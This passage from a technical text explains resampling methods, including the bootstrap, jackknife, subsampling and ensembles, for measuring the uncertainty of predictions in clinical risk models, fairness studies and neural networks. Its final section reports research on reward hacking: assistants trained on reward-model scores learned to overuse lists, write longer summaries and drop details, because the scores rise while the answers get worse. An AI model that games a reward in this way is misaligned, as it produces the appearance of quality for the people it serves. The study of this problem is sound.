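The jackknife needs only $n$ refits, but it fails for estimates that do not change smoothly with the data, such as the median in Efron's example. Removing one observation can only move the median part of the way towards a neighbouring value, so the jackknife depends on the gaps between two or three values in the middle. In large samples, its variance estimate equals the correct value times a random factor with a mean of 2 and a variance of 20, and collecting more data does not remove this error. The median of a bootstrap sample can equal any of the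 observations, and the bootstrap variance estimate converges to the correct value.

Subsampling draws $m < n$ of the $n$ examples without replacement, so no example appears twice. It can work for some irregular estimates on which the ordinary bootstrap fails. Estimates from smaller data sets vary more, so the analyst has to rescale the result. For an average, multiplying the variance across subsamples by $m/(n-m)$ gives the right variance for the full-data average, and with $m = n-1$ this is the jackknife's correction. Other estimates may need a different scaling, which the analyst has to know.

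The parametric bootstrap simulates new outcomes from the fitted model. For the five-point line, we would add normal noise with variance 0.633 to the fitted values, which reproduces the textbook standard error of 0.25. Efron and Gong (1983) observe that a good parametric analysis can be far more efficient than resampling when its assumptions hold, but that those assumptions are often hard to justify.

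All the versions so far treat examples (or their errors) as independent. Suppose someone copied the five-point data set 20 times and we mistook the 100 rows for separate observations. Resampling single rows would give a standard error of about 0.02, although the copies contain no new information. Resampling whole groups, each holding all the copies of one point, would bring it back to 0.33.

The block bootstrap resamples measurements taken over time, where neighbouring values resemble one another. It draws blocks of consecutive observations and joins them into a new series. Short blocks break up the dependence between neighbouring values and make the uncertainty look too small, but long blocks leave too few different blocks to draw from.

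The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every example and gives each one a random positive weight. One way is to draw a number from an exponential distribution for each example and divide it by the average of all the draws. Refitting then minimises the weighted loss. In the five-point example, every such refit has a slope. The method also helps with rare categories, because a category with only one example would be missing from 37% of ordinary bootstrap samples.

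Varagnolo, Pimonova and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Learning for Multi-Objective Chemical Search*, use the Bayesian bootstrap to decide which molecules to simulate next. Their linear models predict chemical properties from about 10,000 structural features. A setting $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the bootstrap weights the molecules. Small values concentrate the weight on a few molecules, which spreads the predictions further apart. The researchers adjust $\alpha$ during the search to keep this spread in line with recent errors. In a search for metal-organic compounds, the adjustment gave the better set of candidates in 52% of comparisons and the worse set in 21%. Because those errors come from every source, the adjusted spread no longer measures data variability alone.

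### The infinitesimal jackknife as a cheap substitute

Refitting 200 times is expensive when one fit takes a day. The infinitesimal jackknife avoids it by treating a bootstrap sample as a set of weights. Let $N_i$ be the number of times that example $i$ appears. Each count has a mean of 1 and a variance of $1-1/n$, and any two counts have a covariance of $-1/n$ because the total is fixed. If $I_i$ is the influence of example $i$ on the slope, a linear approximation to the refitted slope is

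$$b^* \approx b + \sum_i I_i\,(N_i-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(b^*) \approx \sum_i I_i^2 - \frac1n\Big(\sum_i I_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i I_i^2.$$

The last step works because the influences sum to zero at the minimum of the loss. The result is the sandwich estimate from the earlier discussion of influence functions. It requires one fit and one set of influences instead of many refits. Efron showed that the ordinary jackknife is nearly the same calculation, except that it deletes observations instead of taking derivatives.

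The linear approximation is good when each example has little effect on the estimate and the estimate changes smoothly with the examples' weights. A dataset of five points does not meet the first condition. Each point is a fifth of the data, so drawing it zero or three times in a bootstrap sample changes the weights substantially. Here the linear formula gives 0.11, while the exact pairs bootstrap gives 0.33.

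Fitting procedures that select variables violate the second condition, because a small change in the weights can add or remove a predictor. The earlier tests showed that influence estimates also poorly predict the results of retraining large networks.

### Repeating the whole recipe

A refit should repeat every step that used the data, including choosing predictors, filling in missing values and tuning settings. If an analyst selects three predictors from the original data and then refits only their coefficients, the results won't reflect the uncertainty in the selection. The selection can vary widely, as in Tsao's simulations, where one procedure chose 21 different sets of predictors across 100 data sets.

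Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, trace this point in medicine back to 1989, when Altman and Andersen bootstrapped a survival model together with its stepwise selection of variables. The resulting intervals for individual patients' risks were markedly wider than those calculated from the final model alone.

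Tuning a model by cross-validation inside a bootstrap refit can favour settings that are too flexible. Cross-validation tests the model on examples held out from its training, but a bootstrap sample contains duplicates, so copies of one example can land on both sides of the split. The model then seems to predict unseen examples better than it does. Keeping all copies of an example on the same side avoids this.

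### A multiverse of risk models

Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as death within 30 days. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Collins and co-authors compare the model a research team publishes with the many others the team would have published had it recruited different patients. They recommend repeating the full original procedure for developing the model on at least 200 bootstrap samples, then using each resulting model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.

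Their main summary, the mean absolute prediction error, is the average absolute difference between a patient's bootstrap predictions and the original prediction. Despite its name, it does not directly measure how far predictions are from the truth. They also plot the bootstrap predictions against the original ones. A classification instability index gives the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of a decision threshold from the original model.

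They applied these steps to 40,830 heart attack patients. The model was a logistic regression with eight predictors, including age, blood pressure and previous heart attacks. It used the lasso, a penalty that shrinks coefficients and can set some to zero. They then repeated the steps on a random subset of 500 patients.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 2,851 | 35 |
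| c-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mean absolute prediction error, average patient | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Mean absolute prediction error, worst patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Bootstrap risks for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |

The c-statistic measures how often the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. It was slightly better for the small data set, and it mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 across that data set's bootstrap models. A team that looked only at this measure would not have noticed the instability. The average disagreement of 0.023 is small in absolute terms, but it is about a third of the overall death rate of 0.07.

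With a decision threshold of 0.1, some patients with an original predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance that another of the small-sample models would put their risk below the threshold. With the full data, such reversals were rare except for patients very close to the threshold.

Riley and Collins had already studied the problem by simulation, which let them draw new samples from the true source instead of imitating them with resampling. One predictor determined the risk, and ten others were pure noise. They developed 1,000 lasso models at each sample size and applied all of them to the same 100,000 simulated people.

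The average predicted risk, whose true value was 0.5, stabilized fairly quickly as the training set grew. Its 95% range was 0.36 to 0.64 with 50 training examples, 0.42 to 0.58 with 100, and 0.49 to 0.51 with 5,000. Predicted risks for individuals varied much more. With 100 examples, predictions for one randomly chosen person with a true risk of about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

The standard criteria for this problem require at least 385 examples. At that size the calibration curves, which compare predicted risks with observed rates, looked reasonably stable, but individual predictions varied widely. Even with 5,000 examples, predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1. The lasso had a lower average error than an ordinary regression on all eleven predictors, but its error varied more from one training set to the next.

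*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* reports a similar gap for another clinical problem. With 456 patients, the intervals for some individuals ran from about 0 to 1 under both the lasso and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to bootstrap samples. Forests with deeper trees did worse than those with shallow ones. Averaging over bootstrap samples reduces the variation of a single tree, but it does not make the forest stable when the whole data set changes.

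### How many patients a prediction rests on

*Effective sample size* (2023) turns this kind of spread into a number of patients. Suppose we ignored the model, found $N^*$ patients with exactly the same predictor values as a new patient, and used the average of their outcomes as the prediction. The effective sample size is the value of $N^*$ at which this average would be as variable as the model's prediction:

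$$N^* = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}.$$

The second form applies to a yes-or-no outcome with risk $p$. For a straight line, the same ratio is one divided by the leverage at $x$. The prediction from the five-point line is therefore based on the equivalent of 5 points at $x = 3$, 1.7 at $x = 5$, and 0.03 at $x = 20$.

The 2023 paper derived formulas for regression models. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to extend the measure to machine learning. They fitted five kinds of model to the 23,034 American patients in the same heart-attack data, with 15 candidate predictors. They then refitted each kind 200 times with the parametric bootstrap, simulating new deaths from the fitted model's predicted risks.

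| Model | Median effective sample size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 to 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 to 1,643 |

The elastic net is a logistic regression with a penalty on its coefficients, and XGBoost adds up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had c-statistics of 0.82 or 0.83. But for a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 4 means a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, compared with half a percentage point for an effective sample size of 2,532.

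To save time, the researchers did not tune the random forest, so its median of 4 comes from one forest with the software's default settings. The table does not show that logistic regression is the most trustworthy model, because the measure assumes that each model is correct. Logistic regression uses all 23,034 patients to estimate each coefficient, which makes its predictions stable whether or not its formula is right. A random forest relies more on patients who resemble the new one, so it makes weaker assumptions and its predictions vary more.

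The largest effective sample sizes for logistic regression exceed the number of patients in the data, and they occur where the predicted risk is extremely low. If the regression's score has variance $v$, the delta method gives $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx p^2(1-p)^2v$, so $N^* \approx 1/\big(p(1-p)v\big)$. At the same $v$, a patient with a risk of 0.1% has an effective sample size about 65 times that of a patient with a risk of 7%.

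Thomassen and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from known models, where they could calculate the right answer. For logistic regression, the ordinary bootstrap agreed with both the formula and the right answer, but its values were much too high for the random forest and too low for the neural network. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all the models. To limit computation, the researchers tuned each model once and kept the same settings across the simulations, so these tests leave out the variation due to tuning.

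Users seldom have the training data needed for a bootstrap. Thomassen and colleagues suggest that developers save a compact copy of each refit and release these copies with the main model. Anyone could then run all the copies on a new patient and calculate the spread of their predictions.

### Classifiers that disagree about the same person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, brought the same question to research on algorithmic fairness, which often compares a model's error rates between groups such as men and women. Most such studies examined one model or a handful. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 bootstrap models for each task and compared their decisions about each person in a fixed test set. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models say no and $B_1$ say yes, the share of pairs of models that agree is

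$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A value of at least 0.75 requires 87 of the 101 models to give the same answer.

One of the data sets, COMPAS, is used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With random forests, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which means that models trained on different samples were almost as likely to disagree about them as to agree. On Old Adult, a census data set, most people scored above 0.9, but the models disagreed more about men than about women. COMPAS showed no such difference between racial groups.

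The researchers then built ensembles that take a majority vote but leave a person unclassified when self-consistency is below 0.75. On Old Adult, the error rate was 17% for single forests and 8% for the ensemble on the people it classified. It would have been close to 40% on the people the ensemble left unclassified. On COMPAS, simple ensembles of this kind would leave nearly half the people unclassified. A second version averages out some of the variation before it votes, so it leaves fewer people unclassified but makes more errors.

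Cooper and colleagues also found that in almost all their tasks, error rates differed little between groups after they accounted for this disagreement, even though they used no method designed to improve fairness. Individual models' error rates for the same group varied widely from one refit to the next. Earlier studies based on a few models may therefore have mistaken sampling variation for a stable bias.

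That conclusion has limits, because an ensemble that abstains can look fair by leaving out the people who account for the difference between groups. On Old Adult, it abstained more often for men. A small average gap across many models also doesn't help someone judged by a single model with a large gap.

Self-consistency can be equally low whether the models' risk estimates differ slightly or widely. If a person's estimated risk moves only between 0.49 and 0.51, the models will split evenly between the two classifications although they agree closely on the risk. They will also split evenly if it moves between 0.1 and 0.9. The predicted probabilities are needed to tell these cases apart.

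A follow-up study by Ko and colleagues found that fairness emerges in ensembles of deep networks, according to Cooper and colleagues. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), restates the results and describes work on applying their lessons to law and policy.

### Too many parameters for the examples

The standard theory of the bootstrap assumes that the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of parameters $p$. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested the bootstrap on linear regressions in which $p$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$. Their simulations used 500 examples, independent errors and a model of the right form, and they checked the confidence interval for just one coefficient. Both common versions of the bootstrap failed, one by giving intervals that were too narrow and the other by giving intervals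 that were too wide.

The residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. A regression with many parameters partly fits the noise, so its residuals have an average variance of only $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. With least squares, the 95% intervals missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time at $p/n = 0.3$ and about 20% of the time at $p/n = 0.5$. In the five-point example, $p/n$ is 0.4, so the residual bootstrap's variance is exactly 0.6 times the textbook value.

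The pairs bootstrap gives intervals that are too wide when a regression has many parameters relative to its number of examples. With $n = 500$ examples and $p = 250$ parameters, the original regression has 250 more examples than parameters. A bootstrap sample contains only about 316 different examples, 66 more than the number of parameters, so the refits vary much more than fits to real new samples would. At $p/n = 0.5$, the bootstrap variance was about three times too large, and the intervals were 80% wider than necessary and almost always contained the true value. Above $p/n = 0.63$, a large bootstrap sample almost always has fewer different examples than parameters, so the refit has no unique solution.

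The jackknife also overestimates the variance, on average by a factor of $1/(1-p/n)$. Its estimate for the five points is instead too low, which shows how unreliable it is in a sample of that size.

For least squares, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$, where $h_i$ is the leverage, repairs the residual bootstrap. El Karoui and Purdom also repaired the pairs bootstrap by giving the examples weights that vary less, but how much less depends on how the inputs are distributed. At $p/n = 0.5$, the correct setting was 0.92, and using 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large. They conclude that a universal bootstrap may be hard to achieve when there are many parameters.

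Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, replace resampling with a generative model. They train a diffusion model on the original examples, so that it learns to turn random noise into realistic data, and then draw new examples from it. A data set of 500 drawn this way contains no duplicates. In simulations, the bootstrap variance stayed close to the correct value when the inputs were independent of one another, but it was less accurate when some examples had much larger inputs than others.

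The method can fail even when the generated data looks right overall. Liang and Ma construct cases in which the generated distribution gets ever closer to the true one while the bootstrap variance grows without limit. As in the five-point example, a few nearly degenerate samples with extreme slopes dominate the variance. The method also fails if the diffusion model learns only the residuals, because the regression has already removed part of the noise from them.

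Bootstrap refits can also be averaged, which can help even where their spread misstates the uncertainty. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Bootstrap Ensemble Classifiers* (2025) cites work showing that averaging least-squares fits over subsets of the data acts like a penalty on large coefficients. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, a case that El Karoui and Purdom's theory does not cover.

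### What no resample contains

A bootstrap sample contains only observations from the original data. If that data comes from an unrepresentative group, so does every resample, and the refits may agree closely on an answer that is wrong outside that group.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) developed models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. In one comparison, they changed only the training sample, keeping the hospital and the type of logistic regression the same. The 95% range of a patient's predicted risks was on average 0.22 wide with 400 training patients and 0.04 wide with 10,000.

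They also varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements, the treatment of missing values and the hospital that supplied the data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). The 594 combinations, with 100 samples each, gave 59,400 models for each sample size. With 10,000 training patients, the average range was now 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. On average, 11% of the models put a patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the majority, only slightly fewer than the 12% with 400 training patients.

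The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients at each hospital, so the precise figures depend partly on the quality of the synthetic data. The researchers also chose the 594 combinations, and a different selection would give a different range. Even so, a bootstrap of the original logistic regression, trained on 10,000 patients, would have given a range of roughly 0.04 and missed the rest of the variation. Models based on decision trees varied more from one training sample to the next, and their ranges shrank more slowly as the samples grew. All the Leuven patients had surgery, so resampling would not show how the models behave for patients whom doctors decided not to operate on.

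The same limit applies to regions of the input space without examples, where the spread of the refits depends entirely on how the model extrapolates. Refitted lines spread farther apart as they extend beyond the five points. If the model instead predicts the outcome of the nearest training example, each refit's prediction beyond $x = 5$ is the outcome of the rightmost point in its sample, which is 6 in 67% of samples and 4 in most of the others. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.90 at $x = 6$ and still 0.90 at $x = 1{,}000$.

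## Data variation and training randomness in neural networks

Refits of the five-point line vary only because the data does, but a neural network can also change when the data stays the same. Suppose we add to the line the earlier neuron that outputs zero on all five inputs:

$$y = a + bx + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x).$$

Unless training penalises large weights, $c$ keeps its random starting value. Every run then fits the same line to the data, but the prediction at $x = 0$ is $1.3 + 0.5c$, which varies between runs. If $c$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, these predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5. Variation in the data contributes a standard deviation of 0.83, the standard error of the intercept. More data at the same five inputs would reduce the variation due to the data but not the variation due to the starting value.

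In a full-sized network, almost every weight starts at a random value. The loss has many minima, and the starting weights help determine which one training approaches. The order of the data matters too, because training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compared these two sources of randomness in language models. An average of several models predicts better than a single one, and varying either source alone gave most of that improvement.

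Fixing the seed may not remove all the variation. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) describes eight repeats of language-model training runs with the same data, settings and nominal seed. Their results differed from the originals by up to 0.0029. A likely cause is that parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

### Several seeds on each of several data sets

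A nested design separates the two causes by training networks with different seeds on each of several data sets. Networks trained on the same data differ only because of their seeds. Averaging over the seeds for each data set then shows how much the data matters. For a prediction $f$ that depends on the data $D$ and the seed $s$, the variance splits as

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathrm{E}_s[f]\big)}_{\text{data variability}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(f)\big]}_{\text{training randomness}}.$$

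In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, an early draft of their 2023 paper, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) use this split between data variance and seed variance and note that it requires a lot of retraining. With $m$ seeds per data set, each data set's average still contains some seed variation, so the variance of these averages overstates the data variance by $1/m$ of the seed variance.

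In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates apply the nested design to mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Their basic algorithm uses the Bayesian bootstrap to train one network on each of many random reweightings of the training examples, then computes the mutual information from the networks' predicted probabilities for the test examples.

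They prove that, as the data grows, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1. The proof requires a model of the correct form with identifiable parameters, so it does not directly cover neural networks. For two classes, both quantities are approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

when entropy uses natural logarithms. A given variance therefore counts about 25 times as much at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.5$.

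Writing $p_{D,s}$ for the prediction from data set $D$ and seed $s$, and $h$ for entropy, the mutual information splits into

$$\underbrace{h\big(\mathrm{E}_{D,s}[p_{D,s}]\big) - \mathrm{E}_D\big[h(\mathrm{E}_s[p_{D,s}])\big]}_{\text{resampling part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_D\big[h(\mathrm{E}_s[p_{D,s}]) - \mathrm{E}_s[h(p_{D,s})]\big]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

Suppose two seeds give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 when the model is trained on one data set, and 0.5 and 0.1 when it is trained on another. The overall average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. The averages for the two data sets are 0.7 and 0.3, each with an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the four separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.73 bits. Resampling therefore contributes 0.12 bits (1 − 0.88) and the seed contributes 0.15 bits (0.88 − 0.73).

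A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different seeds, so its mutual information has no resampling part. The mutual information has the same formula as the seed part, but with the original data in place of the resampled sets.

### How large each part is

Jain and Bates tested the split on four classification tasks. For three of them, they trained 25 networks on the original data and 25 on each of 25 reweighted versions, for a total of 650 networks per task. For the fourth, ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 10 networks on the original data and 10 on each of 10 reweighted versions, for a total of 110.

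| Task | Training examples | Model | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | image network trained from scratch | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | image network trained from scratch | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 120,000 | fine-tuned language model | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
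| Skin lesions (benign or malignant) | 900 | small network on pretrained features | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted through the origin across the test examples. The rank correlation compares the deep ensemble with the seed part. Training randomness was the larger part in every task, and deep ensembles measured it well. Jiménez and colleagues (2025), whom Jain and Bates cite, also found that training randomness often dominates in regression.

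The ratios are slightly too high because the number of seeds is limited. When the networks' predictions differ only a little, $B$ seeds per data set add about $1/B$ to the ratio. Correcting for this would lower the ratio from 0.11 to about 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.30 to about 0.20 on ImageNet. The resampling method affects the ratios more. With the ordinary bootstrap, which leaves some examples out, they were 0.24 on CIFAR-10, 0.47 on AG News and 0.61 on skin lesions.

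A ratio of 0.66 means that resampling accounts for 40% of the total, so a deep ensemble of skin-lesion classifiers would miss a large part of the uncertainty. Besides having a small data set, this task used a fixed pretrained network to supply the image features. Only a small network on top of it varied between runs, which probably reduced the training randomness. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 2,500 images, the ratio rose only to 0.21, and at 12,500 images it was 0.22. Less data increased the relative importance of resampling, but the size of a data set alone does not determine the ratio.

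The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and reached 83% accuracy, while the same architecture can reach well above 90% with longer training. The split may differ for better-trained networks.

### Bigger ensembles or more data

Jain and Bates suggest that people who want less uncertain predictions may gain more from enlarging an ensemble than from collecting data. A result from Huang and colleagues helps to test this advice. If $V_{\text{data}}$ and $V_{\text{seed}}$ are the two parts of a single network's variance, the average of $m$ networks trained on the same data has variance

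$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{m}.$$

Setting $V_{\text{seed}}$ to 1 and using the measured ratios for $V_{\text{data}}$ gives the following variances. This treats ratios of mutual information as ratios of variance, which is reasonable when the disagreements are small.

| Task | 1 network | 5 networks | 25 networks | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
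| ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| AG News | 1.37 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions | 1.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Going from one network to five lowers the variance a lot in every task. Beyond five, whether more networks or more data helps more depends on the task. With five CIFAR-10 networks, training 20 more would lower the variance from 0.31 to 0.15. Doubling the data would lower it only to about 0.26, assuming that this halves the variance due to the data and leaves the variance due to the seed unchanged. On skin lesions, 20 more networks would lower the variance from 0.86 to 0.70, but doubling the data would lower it to 0.53. The larger ensemble may still be more practical there, since each skin-lesion network took less than a minute to train.

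Adding members to an ensemble makes its average prediction more stable but does not make the members agree more. Their disagreement settles at the level of variation caused by the random seed, which averaging removes from the ensemble's prediction. The remaining uncertainty about that prediction comes from the data, and the members' disagreement does not measure it.

Kim and colleagues directly compared the benefit of ensembling with that of extra data by training language models on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. As they added 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble, the part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of models. Extrapolating this trend gives a minimum loss of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for ever larger single models. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the loss their standard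 recipe would reach with 3.75 times as much data. Part of this gain came from stronger regularisation, since the best single model of that size already matched the standard recipe with 2.09 times as much data. Ensembling contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

An ensemble normally takes more compute to run than a single model, but a smaller model can learn to imitate it. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of the same size.

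### Why bootstrapping has added little to ensembles

In a 2020 workshop paper, *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran found that giving each network in an ensemble its own bootstrap sample had no benefit over simpler ensembles, even after they adjusted for the number of different examples each network saw. Bootstrapped ensembles would seem to capture variation from both the data and the randomness of training.

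The measurements by Jain and Bates suggest two reasons why resampling may not improve an ensemble of neural networks. First, different seeds already make the networks disagree, so resampling adds fairly little variety. Second, resampling makes the individual networks worse. The bootstrap weights have a variance of about 1, and an average with weights this uneven is as variable as an ordinary average of half as many examples. On CIFAR-10, single networks were 83% accurate when trained on the original data and 80% when trained on the reweighted data. On ImageNet, they were 55% and 51% accurate. Averaging 10 ImageNet networks raised the accuracy to 59% with the original data, but only to 55% with a reweighted version.

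Bootstrapping works better for decision trees than for neural networks, because a small change in the data can change an early split in a tree and everything below it. Huang and colleagues note that averaging over resampled data helps most with models that change abruptly in this way.

These results concern the quality of the averaged predictions. A bootstrap can still be useful for estimating how much a prediction would change with new training data, which a plain deep ensemble cannot do.

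### Estimating data variability during training

Brito (2025), in *Twin-Boot*, reduces the bootstrap to two networks and uses their disagreement while they are still training. Both networks start from the same weights, but each trains on its own bootstrap sample. For a layer with $D$ weights, the estimated variance of each weight is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2D}\,\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of either one. Two values give a very poor estimate of a single weight's variance, but averaging these estimates over a layer gives a much more precise estimate of the layer's mean variance. With 10,000 independent weights of equal variance, the relative error would be about 1.4%.

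At every training step, the method adds random noise of this size to the weights, which discourages solutions that work only for very precise weight values. The two networks could still settle in different minima, and the distance between their weights would then be a poor measure of how well the data determines those weights. To prevent this, the method resets both networks from time to time, drawing new weights for each around the average of the two networks' weights, with the current estimate as the variance.

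Brito tested the method on CIFAR-10, where it narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy and made the predicted probabilities more reliable. In a simulated seismic problem, the method reconstructed 900 values of an underground map from 4,096 indirect measurements. Its error was 0.0098, compared with 0.0338 for standard training, and it took 1.4 times as long. The estimated uncertainty was higher where the map's errors were larger.

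These gains do not establish that the uncertainty estimate is accurate. The CIFAR-10 baseline had no added noise, so another way of adding noise might have helped as much. The resets also affect the measurement, because on average they preserve the distance between the two networks. In directions that the data does not constrain, this distance reflects the added noise rather than differences between the samples. The method also keeps both networks near one minimum, which leaves out most of the training randomness that dominated in Jain and Bates's experiments.

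### Repeated pretraining of language models

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses so much computation that few groups repeat it. The largest public collection of repeated runs described in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the paper's own 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed sets the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

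Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. The only outliers were two of the ten largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If four answers are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Similarly, the clinical risk models in the previous section had stable average performance but unstable predictions for individual patients.

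Runs of larger models also have more stable averages than individual results:

- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model. On a grammar test, however, the same models differed by 1.6 points, and the apparent effect of a new training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed.
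- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied greatly on several benchmarks, even when only the starting weights changed, but was fairly stable on one test of sentence completion.
- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) varied the data instead of the seed, giving a 1.6-billion-parameter model three separate data sets for the last tenth of its training. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, while scores on a commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

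None of these experiments trained models from scratch with several seeds on each of several data sets, so they cannot separate the effects of data variation and training randomness in large models. The last experiment probably understates the variability due to data, because all three versions shared the first 90% of their training.

Influence functions could in principle replace some bootstrap refits. Jain and Bates tried this on a small network for handwritten digits, using one trained network to approximate 100 refits. The resulting uncertainty estimate was about a tenth of the estimate from Monte Carlo dropout. They suspect it was smaller because starting from a single network left out the training randomness.

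### Errors that fine-tuned models share

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller data set, takes little enough compute to repeat, but every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The runs can still differ, as the 100 fine-tuned versions of BERT did on sentences with swapped nouns, but they all inherit any errors in the pretrained model that fine-tuning does not correct.

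Reward models, which score answers to a prompt by estimating how much people would like them, are a well-studied example. Developers usually fine-tune a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They then use the scores to train a language model or to choose the best of several candidate answers. Both uses favour answers that the reward model overrates, so the scores can rise while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking.

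In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. A new pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text, because each run used only part of the available text.

On held-out examples from a summarisation task, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

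The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. Summaries chosen by a single reward model scored higher than the original language model's summaries in 85.3% of cases, as judged by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five pretraining runs. This last ensemble also did best when a different language model was the judge.

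Even the members of that ensemble shared errors. When the researchers trained an assistant on the ensemble's scores, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy led to summaries with fewer numbers and other details. All members of the ensemble scored these changes higher, so disagreement between their scores did not reveal the errors.

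Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that for an ensemble of $J$ members

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathrm{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The variance of a deep ensemble has the same form, with the shared part coming from training all members on the same data. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent members would, and adding more members can never reduce it more than two independent ones would.

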